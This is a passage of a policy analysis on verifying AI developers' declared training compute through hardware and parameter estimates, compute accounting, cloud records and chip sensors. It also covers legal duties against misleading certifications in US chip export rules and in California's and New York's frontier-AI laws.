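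In their main text, Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method for regulation because it is simple, works for any training technique and reveals less about a model's design. In their annex, however, they recommend the harmonic mean of the two estimates, which is twice their product divided by their sum.

Legislators should decide in advance which estimate counts when the hardware and parameter methods disagree. Otherwise, a developer near the threshold can calculate both and report the lower. The safest rule would require both estimates and apply the threshold to the higher one, though this would burden a few developers whose models are really just below it. A rule that made the hardware method decisive and used the parameter method as a check would also work.

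The rule would also have to define "utilisation". Engineers use one measure that counts only the distinct operations the model needs and another that counts every operation the chip performs, including repeats. The guidelines' hardware formula refers to "the average percentage of GPU utilisation" (a GPU is the usual kind of AI chip) without specifying which measure to use. A developer could satisfy that wording with either number, so a measured quantity can be as ambiguous as the word "pending".

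### Testing the declared figure

Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than ten times between the two estimates as evidence of non-compliance. This test is lenient, because a developer could report 5 × 10^25 by one method and 9 × 10^24 by the other, a gap of 5.6 times, and still pass. A regulator should at least request the inputs when the estimates differ by more than a factor of two.

The developer supplies the numbers for both estimates, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison would not detect fraudulent reporting, so regulators need at least one figure from someone other than the developer.

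Electricity use is the obvious thing to measure. If each of the 6,000 chips draws 700 watts, together they use about 6 gigawatt-hours in 60 days, before cooling. A developer that declared only 4,000 chips would have to explain why it used about 2 gigawatt-hours more than those chips need. The AI Act already makes developers document a model's known or estimated energy consumption, so the regulator could ask for that figure and check it against the electricity bill.

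Power readings are much more useful for testing a declared run than for finding an undeclared one. Climate simulations and financial models also keep large machines busy for weeks, and Ansari found no published study of how often a power-based test would mistake such work for AI training.

A regulator could also check a declaration against the model's performance. Larger training runs produce better models in a fairly predictable way, so the regulator should question a declaration that reports very little computation for a very strong model. But developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation, so a surprisingly good model may reflect a better method.

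The most direct way to check a declared training run is to repeat part of it. Developers save a model's weights at intervals during training. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure in which a verifier picks two consecutive saves at random, runs the declared code and data from the first, and checks that the result is close to the second. The two won't be identical because chips introduce random differences, but in some experiments these were small compared with the differences caused by a false declaration.

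Repeating the work means handling the developer's weights, data and code, which are its most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues propose doing it on computers that both sides can inspect and guard, and that release only a verdict. They note that researchers have tested the method only on a limited scale.

### Compute accounting

These tests all start from a run that the developer has declared, but a regulator also needs to know whether there were others. Compute accounting addresses this by comparing the total declared use of a set of chips with what the chips could have done. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) uses the term more narrowly, for estimates of a cloud customer's total computing use. That total is an upper limit on the size of any single job the customer ran, even if nobody knows what the customer was doing.

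Baker and colleagues add the comparison with declared uses. One version of their method, applied to the 6,000 chips, goes as follows:

1. The verifier counts the chips and the hours that each was active. Here that is 6,000 × 1,440, or 8.64 million chip-hours.
2. The developer declares every job that ran on them. It declares one, the model with 100 billion parameters.
3. The verifier confirms that the job was real, for instance by repeating random parts of it.
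4. The verifier calculates how many distinct operations the job needed, which is 9 × 10^24.
5. The verifier divides by what one chip does in an hour when it runs efficiently. At 40 percent utilisation that is 1.44 × 10^18, so the job explains 6.25 million chip-hours.
6. The verifier subtracts. About 2.4 million chip-hours, or 28 percent, remain unexplained.

According to Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), the data centre's operator then has to argue that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation. In this case, the chips could have performed about 3.4 × 10^24 operations in those hours. That is too few to train a second model above the European threshold, but enough to push the declared model over it if the developer used them to train that model further and left that training out of its declaration.

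There may be an innocent explanation when chips have done more work than the formula shows. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, and keeping them takes up a lot of fast memory, so developers often discard them and calculate them again when needed. If a developer repeats the whole forward pass in this way, its chips perform eight operations per parameter for each token instead of six, which is a third more. If it also has to redo an eighth of the run after a fault, the figure rises to nine, or 1.5 times what the formula shows.

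The Commission's guidelines let developers leave out recomputation done to save memory. In the example, repeating every forward pass would raise the total from 9 × 10^24 operations to 1.2 × 10^25. If the 40 percent utilisation figure included the repeats, that total would account for all but about 4 percent of the operations the chips performed, and the developer would be justified in reporting the lower estimate.

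A verifier therefore has to allow for repetition, but any allowance can also hide undeclared work. If the rule accepts actual use of up to 1.5 times the declared figure, a developer that repeated nothing could leave a third of its chips' work undeclared and still pass.

Baker and colleagues discuss three ways to limit this, which a verifier could partly combine. The first is to assume that every declared job ran efficiently, as in step 5, and treat any extra chip-hours as unexplained. An honest developer with slow software would fail this test, so they suggest offering it technical help. The second is to estimate the total number of operations from power readings and cap the ratio of total to distinct operations. The strictest cap would forbid repetition, which would make training considerably more expensive. The third is to record power use over time and check that it matches the pattern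 expected of the declared job.

All three need better models of how chips behave. Utilisation can range from below 1 percent to around 90 percent, depending on the work and the software. The power needed for each operation varies with the cooling, the number format and the weather.

Small accounting errors matter a lot in a large data centre. A cluster of 100,000 chips of the same type, running for a year at 40 percent utilisation, performs about 1.3 × 10^27 operations. One percent of that is more than the European threshold. A verifier could account for 99 percent of the cluster's work, far better than anyone can do today, and still be unable to rule out an undeclared model above the threshold. Compute accounting is much more convincing for the 6,000-chip cluster, or for a threshold so high that reaching it would use a large share of any cluster's annual computation.

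### Records and witnesses outside the developer

The accounts also cover only the chips the verifier knows about. A regulator could use several sources to find others and to check the developer's own figures.

| Source | What it can show | Does it exist today? | Who has to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud usage records | The most that a customer could have computed on rented chips | Yes, for billing | Cloud providers, often abroad |
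| Customer identity checks | Who is behind a large rental | In part, under American export rules | Cloud providers, preferably sharing results |
| Register of large clusters | Which companies could carry out a large run | Only piecemeal, from public reports | Cluster owners and chip sellers |
| Whistleblowers | Jobs or buildings missing from a declaration | Yes, with legal protection in the EU | Staff of developers and suppliers |
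| Sensors outside the chips | How hard the chips worked, and in what pattern | Power meters do; secure sensors for verification need development | Data centre owners |
| Signed logs from chips | Operation counts tied to particular chips | Basic counters do; tamper-resistant ones need development | Chip designers, manufacturers and owners |

Cloud records are the easiest place to start, but an invoice for 6,000 rented chips would not show how much time they spent on training rather than, say, answering users' questions. Software can often distinguish the two using signals such as power use and network traffic. Ansari reports that classifiers using such signals recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten kinds of model, but nobody has systematically tested them against customers trying to disguise the work.

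A cloud provider is not an independent source of records when it belongs to the same company as the developer. About three quarters of data centres are also outside Europe, so an EU regulator that wanted the records would usually need another government's help. Erben and colleagues suggest a voluntary scheme in which developers ask their providers for usage data and submit it as proof. This would suit an honest developer just under the threshold, but it wouldn't help regulators check a developer that never asks for the data.

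When a customer spreads its work over several providers, identity checks help only if somebody combines the accounts. Ansari describes a proposal for each provider to track chip-hours per customer and raise a warning at set fractions of a regulatory threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. On the assumptions used above, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP is about 6.9 million chip-hours, so a warning at half the threshold would come at about 3.5 million. With the ownership checks that American export rules have required since November, a regulator would know which accounts belong to one parent company, but someone would still need permission to combine them.

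A register of clusters needs its own threshold, and the one in the 2023 US executive order was too high for Europe's purposes. The order required companies to report clusters with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 FLOP per second, which takes about 100,000 H100s. At 40 percent utilisation, such a cluster would pass the EU's training threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about three days. The invented developer's cluster, at 6 × 10^18 FLOP per second, would not have had to be reported. To include every cluster that could pass the EU threshold within 90 days at that utilisation, a register would have to start at about 3.2 × 10^18 FLOP per second, or about 3,200 H100s.

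Owners might not report everything, so Erben and colleagues would also have chip sellers disclose large transactions. Measurement depends here on paperwork it was meant to replace, because a seller's delivery records are the best evidence that a company has chips it hasn't registered. Satellite images and heat readings can reveal an undeclared building, but Erben and colleagues would use such monitoring only in cases of persistent suspected fraud.

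Whistleblowers can report what no instrument was there to record. Large AI projects tend to involve hundreds of employees, and an undeclared cluster also needs builders, electricians and suppliers. Baker and colleagues point out that an employee can be useful without knowing of any violation. For example, an engineer who reads the part of a declaration that covers her own work may notice that a job is missing. They also suggest that all relevant staff spend the same amount of time in an office guarded by the verifier, so that the employer cannot tell who talked.

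Paying whistleblowers also helps. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives them 10 to 30 percent of the penalties that their tips help to bring in. But nobody can predict how well such a programme would work for AI, because a determined company could keep a secret among a few loyal people.

### Sensors and signed logs

Better instruments would reduce regulators' dependence on cooperative companies and brave employees. Data centres could fit some sensors to existing equipment, outside the chips themselves. A meter on a server's power supply records how hard the chips are working, and a network tap records a sample of the data that passes between them. Owners will fear espionage, so Baker and colleagues propose that both sides examine the designs, inspect samples of the devices and restrict what information leaves the building.

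Scher and Thiergart argue that until those devices are ready, giving inspectors physical access can often substitute for them. Inspectors could count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. They could also limit the connections between groups of, for example, 128 chips, so that each group can answer users' questions but the groups cannot efficiently train a large model together. Limiting connections this way needs only minor changes to existing technology. The inspections also need an owner, or a government, willing to let inspectors in and accept restrictions on how it uses its chips.

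Signed logs would come from the chips themselves. The H100 already has counters for operations, memory use and power. Ansari considers them weak evidence when the owner is uncooperative, because Nvidia designed them for debugging and they can be accessed through the chip's low-level software. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose sealing each chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, which would observe everything passing in and out. If someone tried to open the enclosure, it would erase the secret key the processor uses to sign its records.

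Such a device could sign a statement like "this model was trained with less than X total FLOP" without revealing the actual total. This would address one of the main objections to measurement, that the inputs to both formulas are trade secrets. The invented developer could prove its training run was below a threshold without disclosing its chips, parameters or data.

The log would have to follow a model from one job to the next. Otherwise a long training run could look like several short ones, with the results of each entering the next as ordinary data. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers requiring an audited explanation of outside data or a delay before the chips can use it. The delay might need to last months to discourage developers from joining up successive runs, and that would heavily burden honest users. So a count of operations also needs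 a rule about where one training run ends and another begins.

Nobody will be able to rely on these logs soon. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which drew on a workshop of security, machine learning and policy researchers, lists tampering, privacy, cost and the variety of chip designs as unsolved problems. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years and that the new chips would take another four years to become common. Existing security features also have a discouraging record. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across its own and AMD's versions of two such technologies. Fixing a hardware flaw found after delivery might mean replacing the chips, and Baker and colleagues put the cost of replacing 4 million H100s at $120 billion.

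Some of the components are already in use. Britain's AI Security Institute ran a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined that used secure hardware to test a model without exposing confidential information. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026) gives a small example of the arithmetic behind compute accounting, using a system for billing cloud customers applied to 80 Nvidia, AMD and Chinese chips at Zhangjiang in Shanghai. In the first month the operator billed about 33,000 units of computing, against a physical maximum of about 43,000.

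That comparison catches a provider that bills for more than its chips could have delivered. Regulators usually worry instead that a developer has declared too little, and the comparison does not flag a figure far below the maximum. The maximum itself was partly an estimate, because the designers had to project the speed of two of the five chip types from their specifications.

### Intentions, contracts and future deliveries

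Even perfect instruments would record only what chips have already done. A meter reading on the last day of a 60-day run doesn't show whether the developer will start another run the next day. The parameter method can estimate training compute before training begins, using the planned model size and amount of data, and the AI Act sometimes requires notice at that stage. But that estimate depends on a plan the developer can change. To check the plan, a regulator has to read budgets and internal approvals, or ask the people who wrote them.

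Inspectors can't detect contracts by measuring hardware, either. A cluster that trains its owner's model and a cluster that trains a tenant's model can produce the same power readings and operation counts. American export rules treat the two differently if the tenant's parent company has its headquarters in China. To tell which case it was, an inspector would need a rental agreement and a record of ownership.

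Sensors also cannot detect chips that nobody has switched on. The invented seller that reported "no pending orders from China" had dealings covering 70,000 chips. On 30 June, sensors in every data centre in China and Hong Kong would have detected none of them, even if the aircraft carrying 10,000 was due to land the next morning.

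## The case for broad duties and penalties for misleading statements

A seller could turn American buyers away by telephone so that it can certify that it has no backlog, and neither purchase orders nor sensors would expose this. If regulators wrote a new definition to deal with each such trick, sellers could read it and look for a way round it, and they know their business better than officials do. Supporters of a broad duty would instead forbid companies to leave a false impression, whatever words they use, and require them to correct statements that turn out to be wrong.

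Under such a duty, an email telling the sales desk not to accept written orders would become evidence against the seller. An official who found it would have to show that the certificate misled the Commerce Department into believing American buyers were getting their chips, but she would not have to decide whether a phone call counts as a "request".

Existing law doesn't always make it an offence to mislead with a true statement. That depends on the wording of the statute, and American judges have read several statutes narrowly.

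### True answers to the wrong question

Samuel Bronston owned a film company that had bank accounts in several countries. When he testified under oath at a bankruptcy hearing in 1966, a creditor's lawyer asked whether he had any Swiss bank accounts, and he truthfully said no. The lawyer then asked whether he had ever had one, and he replied that the company had had an account in Zurich for about six months. That was also true, but Bronston himself had kept an account in Geneva for nearly five years. A jury convicted him of perjury, but the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction in *Bronston v. United States* (1973).

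The perjury statute punishes a person who wilfully states something material that he does not believe. Bronston believed everything he stated, and only the implication of his answer was false. The Court accepted that he may have meant to evade the question but held that this made no difference. It said the lawyer should have noticed that the answer was about the company and asked again. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Perjury Cases*, part of a manual for prosecutors, the jury considers whether the witness believed his answer, not whether he meant to divert the questioner.

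Two of the opinion's footnotes are useful for designing declarations. In one, the Court considered an example the trial judge had given the jury, in which someone enters a shop 50 times in a day and, when asked how often, says five. The Court doubted that this answer was even technically true, because an answer must be judged against the question asked. In the other footnote, the Court distinguished perjury from fraud. Fraud law punishes people who arrange true statements to create a false impression, because they choose what to say, while a witness mostly answers what lawyers ask. A chip company that drafts its own declaration is closer to the fraud case.

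Suppose a regulator asks the imaginary firm from 30 June whether it has pending orders from China, and the firm replies that no mainland customer has an order awaiting shipment without conditions. An official at a hearing could follow up at once, but with a written form, somebody has to notice that the firm answered a different question and send the form back. A better question would be: "What is the total number of chips that Chinese companies and their affiliates have ordered, or have said in writing that they intend to buy, and had not received by 17:00 UTC on 30 June?" The correct answer is 70,000, and an answer of 0 would be false.

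The word "total" guards against a problem seen in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Thompson v. United States* (2025). Patrick Thompson borrowed $219,000 from one bank in three loans, and later told the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a banking regulator, that he had borrowed $110,000. Prosecutors charged him under a statute against knowingly making "any false statement". The Court held 9-0 that the statute does not cover statements that are misleading but not false, as SCOTUSblog's *Thompson v. United States* summarises it. The Court presumed that Congress had deliberately left the word "misleading" out of the statute, according to Wiggin and Dana's *Supreme Court Update*.

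The Court sent the question of whether Thompson's own words were false back to the lower courts. According to Cadwalader's *Supreme Court Excludes Misleading Statements From False Statement Liability*, the ruling is likely to affect cases under similar statutes. A legislature that wants to punish misleading declarations should therefore use the word "misleading".

### Half-truths and silence

Even a ban on misleading statements may not cover a company that says nothing. The leading American case is the Supreme Court's *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024). A Macquarie subsidiary stored several liquids, including a fuel oil with a sulphur content of about 3 percent. In 2016 the UN's shipping agency capped the sulphur in ships' fuel at 0.5 percent from 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the cap in its offering documents, and its shares fell about 41 percent in 2018 when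 it announced that customers were renting less storage. An investor sued, arguing that a securities regulation required companies to describe "known trends or uncertainties" likely to affect their income.

The investor relied on Rule 10b-5(b), which forbids a company to omit a material fact needed to keep "the statements made" from being misleading. The Court held that this covers half-truths but not pure omissions. A half-truth is a true statement that leaves out a critical qualification, while a pure omission is silence that has no particular meaning in the circumstances. In the Court's example, a child who has eaten a whole cake tells a half-truth if he says he had dessert, and commits a pure omission if he says nothing.

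A firm that declares "No pending orders from China" tells a half-truth if it knows that the regulator wants to learn about Chinese demand. If it leaves that line of the form blank, it makes a pure omission, which a rule worded like 10b-5(b) would not cover. Congress worded another securities statute more broadly, making companies liable if a registration statement omits a material fact "required to be stated therein". A chip regulator could copy that phrase, list the facts it requires, and make declarants write "0" where they have nothing to report, so that a blank would be a violation and a wrong zero would be a false statement.

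The ruling concerned lawsuits by investors, and the Securities and Exchange Commission can still punish a company for leaving out a required disclosure. An export authority can also discourage omissions without going to court. Under the January rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security applies a presumption of denial to any application that includes neither the certification nor a commitment to supply it before export.

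### Certifications that stay in force

American export rules already contain a broad duty. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 764*, as in force in December 2025, forbids anyone from making a "false or misleading" statement or certification to the bureau, or concealing a material fact, in connection with an export, an export document or an investigation. It also covers statements that reach the bureau through somebody else, so a buyer that gave the seller a false list of remote users would arguably have misled the bureau. Collecting a fine would be harder if the buyer were in China.

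A precise definition can weaken the ban on misleading statements. Suppose Congress had enacted the November bill's definition of backlog and the seller had no backlog under that definition. The seller's lawyers would argue that Commerce could not have misunderstood a term from its own statute. The ban on concealment might work better, because Commerce would want to know that the seller was refusing written orders, whatever "backlog" means. But a company may not be concealing a fact merely by not mentioning it, so the form should also ask whether the seller has limited or stopped taking orders.

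Part 764 also treats every certification as "continuing in effect". Anyone who has made one must notify the bureau in writing of any change in a material fact or intention. The duty begins as soon as the person receives information from which a "reasonably prudent person" would know that a change has happened or may happen.

The duty to report changes helps with the promises in the January rule. Suppose a seller certifies in June that its exports will not delay American orders, and in September a factory fault forces it to choose between American and Chinese customers. If it plans to serve the Chinese customers first, it must tell the bureau at once. A seller that accurately named a data centre's remote users must also report a new Chinese tenant once it learns of one. But the duty covers only what the seller finds out, so a seller that never asks the data centre may never have anything to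 report.

A declaration with a fixed cut-off date can also miss later changes. If a firm declares that it had 30,000 chips on order at 17:00 on 30 June, an order for 50,000 more on 1 July doesn't make the declaration untrue. The firm could argue that nothing it represented has changed. The regulator therefore needs a dated count, which an inspector can check, and a separate undertaking from the firm to report any later change above a stated size, such as 5,000 chips.

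The duty to notify refers to changes, so it fits statements that have become outdated better than statements that were wrong from the start. A certificate that was wrong when the company signed it already violates the ban, and the company's main incentive to admit the mistake is a lighter penalty. The bureau treats voluntary disclosure as a mitigating factor and a deliberate decision not to disclose a significant violation as an aggravating one.

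### Bans on misleading statements by AI developers

California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, contains a narrower ban. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* forbids developers of these models to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from them or how they manage it. It also forbids large developers to mislead anyone about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks. The law exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, so an honest but careless statement can still be a violation.

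New York's RAISE Act has the same ban and exemption. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) lists the ban among the final law's requirements. Governor Hochul signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The National Law Review reported that the original version barred developers from "knowingly" making false or materially misleading "statements or omissions" in documents produced under the Act. The amendment dropped "knowingly" and "omissions", which made it easier to punish misleading statements but harder to punish omissions.

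The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), also requires large developers to correct false information. They must file a statement of their names, addresses, owners and contacts, and renew it every two years, or sooner if a material fact changes or a model changes owner. The state can fine a developer $1,000 for each day it fails to correct false information. That is only $365,000 a year, but the fine grows until the developer fixes the error.

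Neither state's ban clearly covers statements about training compute. New York's law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Suppose a developer claims to have used 9 × 10^25 operations to train a model that actually took 2 × 10^26. That figure determines whether the law applies to the model, but it isn't directly a statement about catastrophic risk, so the state might have to pursue the developer for failing to publish the required documents rather than for the false claim. A ban meant to keep declarations accurate should cover statements about any fact that determines whether the declarant has duties.

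### What the company knew

The laws also differ in what an official must prove about the declarant's state of mind.

| Rule | What it forbids or requires | State of mind |
|---|---|---|
| Perjury statute | Stating a material falsehood under oath | Wilful, and without believing the statement |
| Export rules, civil penalty | Misleading the bureau or concealing a material fact | None specified |
| Export rules, criminal penalty | The same | Wilful |
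| Export rules, duty to notify | Reporting changes | What a reasonably prudent person would know from the information received |
| S. 3150, the November bill | Certifying that an export will not cause a backlog | What the seller could reasonably foresee from what it knew |
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | Materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk | None specified, but reasonable statements in good faith are exempt |

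McGuire's doubt that Commerce could prove a certification "knowingly" false is therefore a bigger problem for criminal cases than for civil ones. The export rules mention knowledge in their ban on dealing in illegally exported goods and intent in their ban on evasion, but their ban on misleading statements mentions neither. For a civil penalty, Commerce would mainly have to show that the certificate was misleading.

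The U.S. Senate bill would require a seller to certify that it "cannot reasonably foresee" the export causing an American backlog, or reducing critical production capacity for American buyers, within the next 12 months. The test is based on material information the seller knows, including what it has told investors.

An earnings call, in which executives discuss results and prospects with investors, could then contradict a certification. Suppose a finance chief says in May that the company can deliver 400,000 chips over the coming year, and that American customers have already ordered 380,000 for delivery in that period. In June the company applies to export 50,000 of those chips to China and certifies that it cannot foresee a backlog. It has only 20,000 chips to spare, so the export would leave it 30,000 short. An official could work this out from the transcript of the call, and the company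 could not easily defend itself by saying that the export manager who signed the certificate had missed the call, because the company itself is the applicant.

Most executives are vaguer than this. If the finance chief had said only that "demand will exceed supply all year", the seller could reply that the remark referred to worldwide demand or to a newer chip made on a different production line, or that American buyers would have waited just as long without the Chinese sale. The bill's test is whether the export would cause the backlog, so a general remark about scarcity is a reason to request the order book but doesn't prove that the certification was false.

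If the finance chief first disclosed the shortage on a call in August, after the certification, the export rules' continuing duty would require the company to notify the bureau. The company could avoid the contradiction by telling investors less about the shortage, but then it would risk breaking securities law. If it boasted to investors about strong orders and hid that it could not fill them, it would be telling a half-truth.

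### Penalties and recent cases

Maximum penalties vary widely. For an export violation, the civil maximum can be twice the value of the transaction, and an individual who acts wilfully can go to prison for up to 20 years. The bureau can also take away a company's right to export. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets a maximum of $1 million per violation and allows only the attorney general to sue. An earlier draft set the maximum at $10 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Both states' penalty clauses apply only to large developers. In New York, these are developers with annual revenue above $500 million, for whom $1 million is less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue.

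Suppose the imaginary firm misled the bureau to get a licence for its 20,000 chips, priced at $30,000 each. The sale is worth $600 million, and the maximum civil penalty would be twice that, $1.2 billion. If half the price were profit, the firm would gain $300 million, and a fine alone would make the deception unprofitable only if the chance of paying the maximum were more than one in four. If the maximum were $1 million, even certain punishment would not deter a deception worth $2 million, unless the state could penalise several violations separately or the firm feared for its reputation.

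Recent export cases show that the bureau will impose the maximum penalty. In February 2026 it fined Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, about $252.5 million over 56 actual or attempted shipments to the Chinese chipmaker SMIC and its subsidiaries, according to Mondaq's *Export Enforcement Update*. The equipment was worth about $126 million. Mondaq's *Applied Materials Enforcement Action* (2026) reports that the fine was the most the statute allowed.

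The company had sent partly built machines from Massachusetts to South Korea for completion. It reasoned that the work there was a "substantial transformation", which made the machines foreign products outside the export rules. The bureau replied that the phrase appears nowhere in those rules. Supporters of a broad duty worry about convenient interpretations like the company's, but the bureau rebutted this one with the existing rule that goods of American origin remain under control wherever they are.

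The German technology company Bosch agreed to pay $36 million over exports to Huawei. After cooperating, it became the first company to avoid prosecution under a new Justice Department policy (Law360, *Bosch Receives First DOJ Declination Under New Policy*). Later, on 1 October 2026, federal agents arrested the owner of a Californian technology company. He is charged with smuggling to China more than $300 million of servers containing processors used for AI (U.S. Department of Justice, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026).

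The allegations in all three cases centre on where goods went. To punish a misleading certificate about American supply, Commerce would have to reconstruct what the seller knew about hundreds of orders, and sellers can learn little from these cases about how it would do that. *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that penalties are rising while the government's training and outreach have slowed. This makes a vague duty a bad fit, because companies need guidance on what officials consider misleading.

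### Cautious filings and difficult proof

The main objection to a broad duty is that companies will protect themselves by saying as little as possible. A LessWrong discussion of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* suggested that under California's ban, a developer's safest course might be not to talk about catastrophic risk at all. The Supreme Court had a similar concern in *Bronston*, where it thought witnesses would be unsure how far they were responsible for a questioner's misunderstanding and would fear having a jury decide.

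A chip seller under a vague duty might write, "The company may from time to time have discussions with parties in China that some would regard as orders." Nobody could call this misleading, but the bureau would learn nothing from it. The seller might also report too much. If it had 200 American orders whose delivery dates changed every week, and it reported each change, the bureau would get more than 10,000 notices a year.

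Prosecutors would also have trouble. If the imaginary firm answered 0 when asked about pending orders, its lawyers could argue that an experienced export official should have known that a letter of intent isn't an order.

Supporters can reply that companies can stay silent only when a statement is voluntary. California and New York require large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new model, and a developer that doesn't publish them faces the same maximum penalty as one that misleads. Company executives may well say less in interviews, which would be a loss to the public, but regulators can require the information they need. They can also prevent vague filings by asking for a number, and avoid getting too many notices by requiring notice only of changes above a minimum size.

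The Applied Materials case is encouraging for regulators who need to prove why a company chose a particular reading of a rule. The bureau could point to internal messages about possible delays, the risk that it would refuse a licence, and the possibility of losing SMIC's business to competitors. A company that chooses a reading because it is convenient often has to explain the choice to its staff, and the explanation stays in its files.

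A broad duty also gives an honest company a reason to say how it has interpreted the terms of its declaration. The imaginary firm could have added the words "counting only unconditional orders from mainland buyers that await shipment". The regulator would have known what to ask next, and the firm would have had a good defence. Officials would not have had to foresee the ambiguity, because the firm's lawyers knew about it when they drafted the sentence.

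A dishonest company will add those words only if it expects somebody to find the other orders. The bureau's leniency for voluntary disclosure also depends on the risk of discovery, because a company qualifies only if it comes forward before the government has learned substantially the same facts elsewhere and opened an inquiry. If no customer complains and no employee talks, the company can wait indefinitely without losing anything.

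## The case against detailed declarations

Document rules, meters and broad duties would make companies tell governments more than they do now, but supporters of the fourth view want governments to ask for less. They argue that no company could honestly sign some of the certificates Congress has proposed, that training compute is a poor guide to what a model can do, and that order books and training details are too valuable to hand over. They also worry that a carefully completed form can reassure officials even if it contains no useful information.

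### A certificate that nobody can sign

The chip industry objected to the GAIN AI Act within days. Neuffer (2025), president of the Semiconductor Industry Association, wrote to congressional leaders on 5 September 2025 that it would be "virtually impossible" for any company to make the required certification. Chips take a long time to make and many are made to order, so he feared ordinary production time would count as a backlog. He also thought any American could halt an export indefinitely just by signalling interest in buying.

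The first fear was plausible under the September wording. Suppose a seller can make 120,000 chips a quarter, each chip takes 26 weeks to produce, and American customers order 100,000 a quarter. The seller can fill every American order as fast as production allows and still have 20,000 chips a quarter to spare. But because production takes two quarters, it always has 200,000 American chips on order and undelivered. If every unfilled request counts as backlog, the seller can never export the spare chips.

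Now suppose American orders rise to 130,000 a quarter. The seller stops exporting and sells Americans every chip it makes, but still falls another 10,000 chips behind each quarter. An order becomes overdue only after 26 weeks, so about 20,000 chips would be overdue at the end of the first year, and the number would keep growing.

The November bill dealt with the complaint about production time by counting only requests that the seller can't meet within standard lead times. The seller with 20,000 spare chips could then certify that it had no backlog, but the seller with 130,000 orders a quarter still could not, unless it started quoting longer lead times. The bill's sponsors would presumably be content with that, since they wanted Americans served first. But a certificate that no seller can sign during a shortage amounts to an export ban until the shortage ends. Congress could enact that ban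 openly, without requiring anyone to inspect order books.

The November bill only partly addressed the complaint about expressions of interest, because one unreasonable purchase order or one late delivery can still stop an export. A tolerance would help. For example, the seller could certify that no more than 2 percent of the chips due to American customers in the past year arrived over 30 days late. A seller with 5,000 late chips out of 400,000, or 1.25 percent, would pass, and an accountant could check the percentage against delivery notes.

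Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025), published a month after the Senate bill, also criticised the new definition. A seller that cautiously quotes long delivery times might face officials who consider shorter times standard. Chip companies also depend on other firms' factories, so a backlog can develop through no fault of their own. A shortage that was hard to predict can look obvious a year later, when an official is deciding whether the seller should have foreseen it.

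A written delivery date on each accepted order would settle most arguments about lead times. Hindsight is harder to deal with, but the seller could file the supply and demand forecast it used when it signed, so that an official would later judge the seller on the same numbers. An unforeseeable factory fault wouldn't make the seller's certificate about the next 12 months false. The certificate about current backlog has no such allowance, so an overdue order would block the export whoever was to blame.

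No definition can answer Brookings' main objection, which is to the right of first refusal itself. A Chinese buyer that knows an American company can take the deal at the last minute will offer less for the chips. Brookings also argued that electricity was limiting American AI more than chips were, and quoted Microsoft's finance chief, who said in October 2025 that the company had been short of space or power rather than processors. That argument is hard to reconcile with Neuffer's letter, because if American buyers had no use for more chips, sellers would have little backlog and could sign the certificate easily.

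Both critics have ties to companies with a stake in the outcome. Neuffer speaks for the companies that would have lost sales, and Brookings discloses donations from Amazon and Microsoft. Those two donors buy huge numbers of chips and stood to gain from first refusal, so their donations are a poor explanation for Brookings' opposition.

### Whether compute is the right thing to declare

Critics of regulating AI by training compute make a different argument, that regulators would learn little about danger even if companies declared the figure accurately. The computer scientist Sara Hooker made the best-known version of this argument in 2024, in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She pointed out that small models regularly outperformed much larger ones from a year or two earlier. Developers can also improve a model without more training compute, by using better data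 or by letting the model do more computation when it answers a question. Hooker wanted thresholds that are adjusted as the field changes, and an index that combines compute with other signs of risk.

The usual answer is that compute is only a first filter. A developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test, and an outsider with the right inputs can repeat the calculation. This answer fits the European rules that Erben and colleagues were advising on. The AI Act's threshold creates only a presumption, and the European Commission can change the threshold or designate a model that falls below it.

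That answer depends on the most capable models using the most compute, at least roughly. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic published some evidence on this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, an essay by its chief science officer (Kaplan, 2026). Faisal reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier (*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, 2026). Outsiders had generally assumed it used much more.

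California and New York both set their threshold at 10^26 operations, so most of those models fall outside the two laws' definition of a frontier model. Anthropic is still covered if it has trained at least one model above the threshold, but California's requirement to publish a report on each new frontier model would not apply to the models below it. Europe's threshold is ten times lower and would cover more of them.

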